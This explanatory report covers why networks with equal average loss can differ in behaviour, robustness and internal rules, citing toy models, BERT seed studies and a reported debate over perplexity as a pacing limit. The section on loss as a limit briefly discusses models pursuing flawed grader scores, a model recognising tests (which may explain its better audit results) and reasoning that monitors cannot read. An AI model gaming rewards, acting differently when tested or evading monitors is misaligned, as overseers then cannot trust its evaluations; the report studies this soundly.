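# Properties of trained neural networks that average loss does not capture

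## Average loss and what it leaves undetermined

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The usual measure of fit is the loss, which is the average error over many examples. Researchers use loss to compare networks, choose between them and forecast progress. But two trained networks with the same average loss can differ in how they behave on unfamiliar inputs, how much changing their weights harms their performance, and how they compute their answers.

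### Networks, training and loss

A small network has most of the parts that matter. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron j multiplies the inputs x by its incoming weights wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight aⱼ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's weights are all the a's, w's and b's, and its representation of the input x is the list of neuron activations σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Large language models stack many layers, include other components and have billions of weights, but each setting of the weights still determines one function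 from inputs to outputs.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. A program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed generally end at different weights. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. Each setting of the weights is a location, and the loss is the height there. A solution is a location that training has reached, together with the computation the network performs with those weights.

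Training loss is the average error on the examples used in training. A network with enough weights can memorize those examples, so researchers also measure the loss on examples kept out of training. This held-out loss estimates the expected loss, which is the average error over the whole data distribution, with each possible input weighted by its probability. Held-out data can therefore expose overfitting, where training loss is low but expected loss is high. This report covers differences between networks that remain even when their expected losses are equal.

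A language model takes a piece of text, called the context, and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its error is measured by cross-entropy loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the example "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after "I really like". Averaging this value over every token gives the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A correct token's loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 4.61 nats if the probability was 1/100, and zero if it was 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an average of 0.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a fair coin flip.

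Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's cross-entropy on unseen text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on new data or with a new loss.

### The case for loss

Cross-entropy is a better summary than most averages, for a reason that one line of algebra makes plain. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token after some context and q for the model's. Then

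cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

Entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove, since people do not always write the same word after "I really like". The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p. It equals the average of log(p/q) over tokens that occur with probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. If two tokens can follow, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.611 nats. An underconfident prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.082 nats to the loss, and an overconfident one of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.154.

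Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that only one function minimises the loss, the model whose probabilities equal the true ones after every context that has nonzero probability under the data distribution. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) treats strict properness as the justification for training classifiers on cross-entropy. Any two models at the minimum therefore give the same probabilities on every input the distribution contains, whatever their size, design or training history.

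Real models stop short of the minimum, but Saunshi and colleagues also proved a guarantee for models that come close. They considered tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive, which a simple classifier can do by a weighted comparison of the model's probabilities for words like "good" and "boring". If the model's loss is within ε of the minimum, the classification loss is at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

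where τ is the loss the classifier could reach with the true probabilities, B limits the size of the classifier's weights, and γ is roughly the share of the language distribution that the task's texts make up. Lower pretraining loss means a tighter bound. With B = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.14.

Evidence from practice supports the same conclusion. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's pretraining record in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Raschka finds it striking how well the published figures still track perceived real-world performance, even though they measure prediction rather than success at tasks. In a controlled experiment, reported in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues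 (2026) trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, to report whether a string of bits holds an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On held-out strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between loss and an accuracy score across the copies was −0.94.

The uniqueness result applies only at the minimum. Above it, equal loss is a far weaker condition, because one model can err on legal prose and another on recipes and still have the same average loss. Even very near the minimum, models with the same average loss can differ greatly in three places.

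### Rare inputs

If a model's probabilities are wrong by 5 nats in a context that makes up one token in a million, the error adds 0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 nats to the average loss. When the right continuation is certain, an error of this size means the model gives it a probability of e⁻⁵, less than one per cent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed held-out set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A near-total failure on the rare context would cancel about two hours of progress at the older rate, or 17 minutes at the newer one, so no one would find it by looking at the loss.

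The same arithmetic applies to the guarantee for classification tasks. Saunshi and colleagues note that if a task's texts make up a thousandth of the distribution, a model with average excess error ε could have an error of 1000ε on the task and none anywhere else. With γ = 0.001 in the bound and the other numbers as before, the second term rises from 0.14 to about 4.5. A classifier that outputs zero for every text has a hinge loss of only 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything useful. This is a worst case, and they expect errors to be spread more evenly in practice. For that situation they prove a sharper bound, which replaces γ with a coefficient that is near 1 if the errors do not depend on the context. How much rare inputs matter therefore depends on where a given model's errors fall, which has to be measured.

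Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, extend the argument from single contexts to a whole ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They begin with an artificial text distribution for which earlier work had proved that a perfect predictor has this ability. They then build a second distribution that matches the first except after a few long prompts of worked examples, where they change the two highest probabilities so that the wrong answer becomes the most likely. Such prompts are extremely improbable, so the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks towards zero as the prompts lengthen, even though a model that matches the second distribution lacks the ability. The proof shows that such a model exists, but ordinary training may never produce one. If it does not, something other than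 the loss is responsible.

Averaging can also hide an error within a single long text. Veličković and colleagues studied a task in which a model must copy a string of bits. In a wide class of transformers, changing a small enough fraction of a long input barely changes the output. If such a model copies a very long string of zeros with near certainty, it will still output all zeros when one bit of the input is changed to a one. The copy is wrong, but the high loss on one token is averaged with low losses on thousands of others, so the log-perplexity approaches zero as the string grows. The team's tests on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B followed this pattern, with more noise in the larger model.

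### Inputs outside the distribution

Rare inputs at least contribute something to the average. Inputs of probability zero contribute nothing, and a model with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let every training example have x₁ = x₂ = x, with x itself as the right answer. The two features are duplicates. The output on such an input is (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss, on the training data and on any amount of held-out data from the same source. At the input (1, −1) the output is w₁ − w₂:

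| w₁ | w₂ | Loss where x₁ = x₂ | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

The initial weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. Because the two features are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. The output at (1, −1) is this difference, so it keeps the value set by the random initial weights. If both weights start at zero, the result is always the even split. A training method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others of equal loss is called an inductive bias.

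Reizinger and colleagues showed that the loss also leaves some of a transformer's behaviour undetermined. They trained it on strings that follow two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in the training distribution and the model's completions of it don't affect the loss. Over 20 seeds, completions of such prompts still made the counts match in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with zero for untrained networks. They then trained two more versions with an extra loss term, one on helpful examples of these prompts and one on poisoned examples. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the counting rule differed widely.

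One remedy is to measure the loss on the unusual inputs too, which works when someone has thought of those inputs and knows the right answers. Even then, loss can be a poor way to rank models. When Veličković and colleagues moved their odd-or-even test from strings of up to 16 bits to strings of 128, the correlation between loss and accuracy went from −0.94 to a positive value, so lower loss no longer went with higher accuracy. The copy of the model with the highest accuracy on the long strings had one of the worst losses there, because it was confident and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

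Machine-learning researchers call this general situation underspecification, meaning that the data and the loss do not determine which function training will produce. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) describes a further problem when scientists use a model as a measuring instrument. The quantity the model effectively measures may change across training runs even when its predictive performance stays stable.

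### Many settings of the weights for one function

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different weights. Swapping two hidden neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. With ReLU neurons, so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! equivalent orderings and d free scaling factors for a layer of d neurons, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that these symmetries give structure to the level sets of the loss, the regions where the loss is equal, so a solution is seldom an isolated point.

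Networks that compute the same function can also differ in their internal activity. Theiss and colleagues studied small networks for XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They described each network's representation by how similar its hidden activations are for every pair of inputs. Some networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. One way to produce such a pair is to add neurons with outgoing weights of zero, which change the hidden activity but not the output. Theiss and colleagues also found that the pattern becomes unique if one selects, among all weight settings that compute the same function, the one with the smallest weights by a suitable measure.

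Even when two networks have identical outputs, their particular weights matter if developers later fine-tune the networks, round their weights to save memory or edit them. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1 returns x for every positive x, and so does one with incoming weight 100 and outgoing weight 0.01. Adding 0.1 to each outgoing weight makes the first neuron return 1.1x and the second return 11x. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) argues that, since prediction depends only on behaviour, a theory of generalisation should separate uncertainty about behaviour from redundancy among the weights that produce it. This seems right for a network that nobody will ever alter.

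### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers call networks loss-matched when comparing them at equal or nearly equal loss. Such a comparison is informative only if the researchers specify which loss they matched, how closely, and on what data.

Models with equal training loss can differ in expected loss, and models with equal accuracy can differ in either. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 99 per cent confident has a cross-entropy of 0.47 nats. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time and always 85 per cent confident has a cross-entropy of 0.42 nats, so the less accurate model has the lower loss.

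The natural way to judge whether two losses are close is to compare how far each is above the lowest possible loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, could measure this distance because they generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could compute. For one of their data sets the entropy, and so the lowest possible loss, was 1.865 nats. Losses of 1.870 and 1.900 on that data would differ by less than 2 per cent, but the second would be seven times as far above the minimum. Liu and colleagues trained models until their losses were almost at the minimum and still found differences on later tasks. Nobody knows the exact minimum for natural text, so it is harder to judge whether two losses are nearly equal.

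A very small gap also doesn't support every conclusion that an exact match would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers models that turn an input into a vector and score each possible output against it, as language models do in their last step. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors are varied enough, their final representations agree up to a linear transformation, but the representations can be far from such agreement if the probabilities are only close, as measured by a small KL divergence. A difference between single runs of two models may also reflect little more than their random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, adds the variation between seeds to the usual statistical test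 and finds that more evidence is then needed to call one model better.

A model's average loss depends on the text it is measured on and how that text is split into tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that perplexity varies with the tokenizer, the vocabulary size and the data set, so figures from different developers are not directly comparable. A careful comparison therefore matches models by perplexity on several kinds of text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, did this for open-weight models and found that the estimated rate at which abilities grow at a fixed perplexity was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or mixed pretraining data.

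Networks that pass these checks can still differ in geometry, robustness and type of solution. Geometry is the shape of the loss landscape around and between solutions. It includes curvature (how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution), whether a region of high loss separates two solutions, and how much of the nearby weight space has almost the same loss, which the local learning coefficient measures. Robustness is how well performance survives changes to the inputs, such as a slightly altered photograph, or to the weights, such as noise, rounding or fine-tuning. Type of solution is the rule or algorithm a network uses to reach its answers, which may differ between networks with the same loss.

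## Frontier language models with near-equal pretraining loss and unequal abilities

In late November and early December 2026, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in public over whether pretraining loss should measure progress in AI. During the argument, loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had long kept secret became public. Some of the two companies' models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. Each loss figure describes a base model, the network at the end of pretraining. The developers trained these networks further before releasing them, which affects how much the comparison proves about loss.

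### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki thinks the intelligence of current models comes mainly from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. He wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

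The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised his reasons in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Perplexity condenses broad ability into one number and saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks. It can also show early signs of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI measured loss on its own held-out code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

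He also concedes four weaknesses listed by Larsen and colleagues. Figures from different companies are hard to compare. A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular ability, so it gives little guidance on which precautions a developer should take. Perplexity doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on the text.

It is hard to say how large an improvement is because the entropy of the text, which sets the lowest achievable loss, is unknown. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.70 nats, a fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.761 would have removed 70 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would have removed 24 per cent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at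 which loss.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted OpenAI's published figures for 13 models against release date and fitted a line with one change of slope, excluding OpenAI's unreleased internal model from the fit. In the fit, the decline speeds up in February 2026 from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, a factor of 7.1, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes roughly seven weeks. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR gives a range of four to ten, as the Swedish outlet Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

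Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a passage with a total loss of 91 nats averages 0.91 per token over 100 tokens, but 1.01 over 90. An uncorrected change would hide real progress in the slow years, but it would not explain the fall in 2026, because the tokenizer changed in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it could be, and OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small.

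The choice of training text may matter too. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include. A larger share of code would lower the loss on OpenAI's test set more than on other text.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve. But he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and the largest is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

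He compares loss with an ability score from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, a model of ability C succeeds on a benchmark of difficulty D with probability σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program fits all the abilities and difficulties to the results at once. According to the reference note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

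机器之心 reported these figures from Kaplan's post, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) has the same scores for the first four models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
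| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The companies measured loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one.

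The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores span 10.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a rule blocking models with a loss below some threshold between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Over a wider range of losses, though, models with lower loss usually score higher. The ten Anthropic models in the table make 42 pairs with unequal losses, and in 41 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is Opus 5.5, which outscores the August internal model despite its higher loss. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic improved both its pretraining and its later training over the same years, and either could have raised the scores.

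According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers pretraining loss a much better guide to ability than total training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, needed less than that.

### Loss as a limit

The other two drawbacks Kaplan gives concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding an extra loss term, or using test data in a different format from the training data. They would lose almost no revenue by doing this, because customers do not pay for low pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on an ability index, developers would have to sell a worse product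 or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of the same objection. A model can be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but subtler versions are easy to construct. If the tokens containing some symbol make up a thousandth of the text and the model gives each a probability of e⁻²⁰, they add 0.02 nats to the average loss, which is equivalent to almost a year of OpenAI's progress at the older rate. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than next-token prediction.

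Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which consist of tasks and graders. A flawed grader can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

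Kaplan also compared four Claude models that entered later training in the same batch. The models with stronger bases scored lower in automated audits, meaning they showed less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it detects the test would produce the same pattern.

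Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In September, Pachocki had described an opposing risk in *An Alien Mind* (2026): better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the point but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve with pretraining too. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track models' abilities after all training, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

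Larsen and colleagues consider overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused, the more serious problem. Under a limit on loss, companies would still have reason to look for better pretraining methods. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They also think existing base models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour the proposal. They argue that a temporary delay helps unless the later surge outweighs the time gained, and that a limit that leaves out later training is incomplete but not harmful.

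### The missing acceleration in ability

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in trend in early 2026, although a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have shown up in ability scores if loss tracked ability closely. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR discussed this discrepancy in a research note of December 5. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that the balance between this and loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

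Perplexity does not capture this second ability because it scores the model's predictions of a fixed text, which leaves no room for intermediate steps. To score well on "17 × 24 = 408", a model must give the first token of "408" a high probability immediately after the equals sign. On a benchmark, it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Both indices allow models to write such steps before answering.

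An index can rise steadily even when the contributions of the factors behind it change. Suppose better use of output tokens raised an index by ten points a year until 2026 and by four a year afterwards, while better pretraining raised it by two points a year until 2026 and by eight a year afterwards. The index would rise by twelve points a year throughout, so it would not show the break in the loss curve.

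Earlier trends fit this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and developers were turning to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three out of four ability measures fit best with a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that only OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, perhaps because it applied large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning to its models later.

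Anthropic's loss curve bends less. Loss fell by 0.063 (about 0.020 a year) from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.025 (about 0.043 a year) in the seven months to the November internal model. METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, and the researchers published it in a format that gets less review than METR's reports. They could test it by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If they are right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should show a break in early 2026.

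### Shared and independent base models

The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI trained both from the same base model. If so, both rows of the table report the same measurement of one network. Later training then produced two different sets of weights, whose losses on the same code could differ. The pair shows that later training can add at least 15 points of ability that the base model's loss does not reflect. No other measurement of the base model, such as a benchmark or a measure of curvature, could reflect it either, because the training that made the difference had not yet happened.

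A regulator who knew only a model's pretraining loss could not tell how much of the model's potential the developer had already drawn out. This would be true even if later training only brings out what the base model already contains. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. On this view, o3's ability was already latent in its base model, and loss measures potential.

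Showing that loss fails to summarise base models would require two bases from separate pretraining runs with equal loss and unequal abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come closest. They must come from separate runs because they have different tokenizers, which a developer fixes before pretraining, and their reported losses are about 0.91 and 0.904. But the different tokenizers make that near-equality doubtful, and the models' later training also differed. GPT-4.5 and o3 have different bases too, but OpenAI trained only o3 to reason at length before answering, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence about the bases.

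A fair comparison would give two such base models the same later training and the same limit on output tokens, or score both before any later training. Neither company has published such a comparison, though researchers have run one on a much smaller scale, with 278 transformers that differ only in random seed.

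## BERT classifiers with the same accuracy and different rules

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, provides an early and well-measured example of networks that perform similarly on average but differ in other ways. In pretraining, BERT learned to fill in words missing from text. To adapt it to a task, researchers add a small classifier that turns BERT's representation of the input into a score for each possible answer, then fine-tune BERT and the classifier together. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the seed, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. This makes the comparison much easier to interpret than one between commercial models, whose developers change many things at once.

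### A word-overlap rule and a syntactic rule

The task was natural language inference. A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of such pairs from several genres of text.

A model can do well on MNLI without analysing grammar, because "entailment" is usually the right answer when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89 per cent of the pairs it covers. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation such as "not", so a model can handle those with one more shortcut and keep the rule.

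The same paper introduced HANS, a test set for telling whether a model uses such shortcuts or reads the syntax correctly. It covers word overlap and two narrower shortcuts, one of accepting any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and one of accepting any that is a complete grammatical phrase from it. Each shortcut has ten sentence templates, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, with 1,000 pairs per template. The nouns and verbs make sense in either order, so a model cannot find the answer by judging plausibility.

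| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | Not entailment | Entailment |

A model that works out who did what to whom gets all three right, while one that only checks for shared words gets only the payment by the actor right.

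### The 100 classifiers on MNLI and HANS

All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI pairs kept out of training. They also made mostly the same mistakes. Of 9,815 pairs, all 100 got 6,526 right and 526 wrong, and any two classifiers agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average. On HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails, accuracy depended heavily on the seed:

| Type of sentence | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
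|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All five types | 5 | 28 | 55 |

With 1,000 pairs of each type, the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 points, so sampling noise cannot explain a range of 66 points. A general tendency to answer "not entailment" cannot explain much of the range either, because every classifier scored at least 93 per cent on the word-overlap pairs whose correct answer is entailment.

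Guessing would score 50 per cent, so even the best classifier had not mastered the syntax of swapped sentences. The seed affected how strongly each classifier relied on word overlap, but all of them failed on passive sentences. The single BERT model in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* had scored 0 per cent on swapped sentences, which partly reflected chance in one training run rather than a general property of BERT.

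McCoy and colleagues compared accuracies, and classifiers with equal accuracy can have different losses. However, the true accuracies may be even closer than the measured ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on a paraphrase task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole data distribution, so most of the apparent variation came from the particular examples in the test set.

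### Underspecification and stress tests

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) attribute such results in general to underspecification, in which a training pipeline selects arbitrarily among models with similar held-out error, even if one of them behaves as the developers want.

A simple model of an epidemic shows how different parameter values can fit the same data but give different predictions. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about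 30 per cent with the first pair and 5 per cent with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between predicting well on the training data and predicting well elsewhere. As an example of such a conflict, one classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had made around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks improve predictions on such images, so every training run that minimises the loss should learn to use them, and every model should fail where the marks are missing. When a pipeline is underspecified, some runs produce models that fail, while others produce models that have the same held-out accuracy but do not fail.

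They propose stress tests, which check a model for specific behaviours that good performance on ordinary held-out data does not guarantee. A stratified test compares accuracy across groups within the data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses data, such as HANS, that differ from the training data in a known way. A contrastive test changes one feature of an input, for example replacing "a man" with "a woman", and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

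To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, they retrain the model several times with a small change such as a new seed. They confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out performance, then run the stress test on each. A large spread in the stress test results suggests underspecification, but they also check whether held-out performance predicts those results. If it does, the copies were not equal in the first place. Finally, they use statistical tests or examine the outputs more closely to find out whether the copies differ systematically or only by chance.

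They applied this procedure to 100 classifiers built on a larger BERT, varying the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed. Accuracy on MNLI ranged from 83.4 to 84.4 per cent. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For accuracy on HANS, choosing the classifier with the best MNLI score would therefore have been almost the same as choosing one at random. MNLI accuracy was a better predictor of accuracy on some other stress tests, with a correlation of about 0.4 for misspelled sentences.

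The same pattern appeared outside language. Among 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten classifiers of eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for ten classifiers of skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, but sampling noise could explain the difference for most of those types.

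### Interpolation between two networks

McCoy and colleagues suggested that their classifiers had ended in different local minima of the loss landscape, all equally attractive to the training procedure. Linear interpolation is a way to look for such separate regions. It works on any two trained networks of the same design, with weights θ_A and θ_B:

1. Choose a proportion α between 0 and 1 and mix the networks weight by weight, θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B. At α = 0.5 this is the plain average.
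2. Measure the loss of the mixed network on a fixed set of examples, without any further training.
3. Repeat for a series of proportions, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
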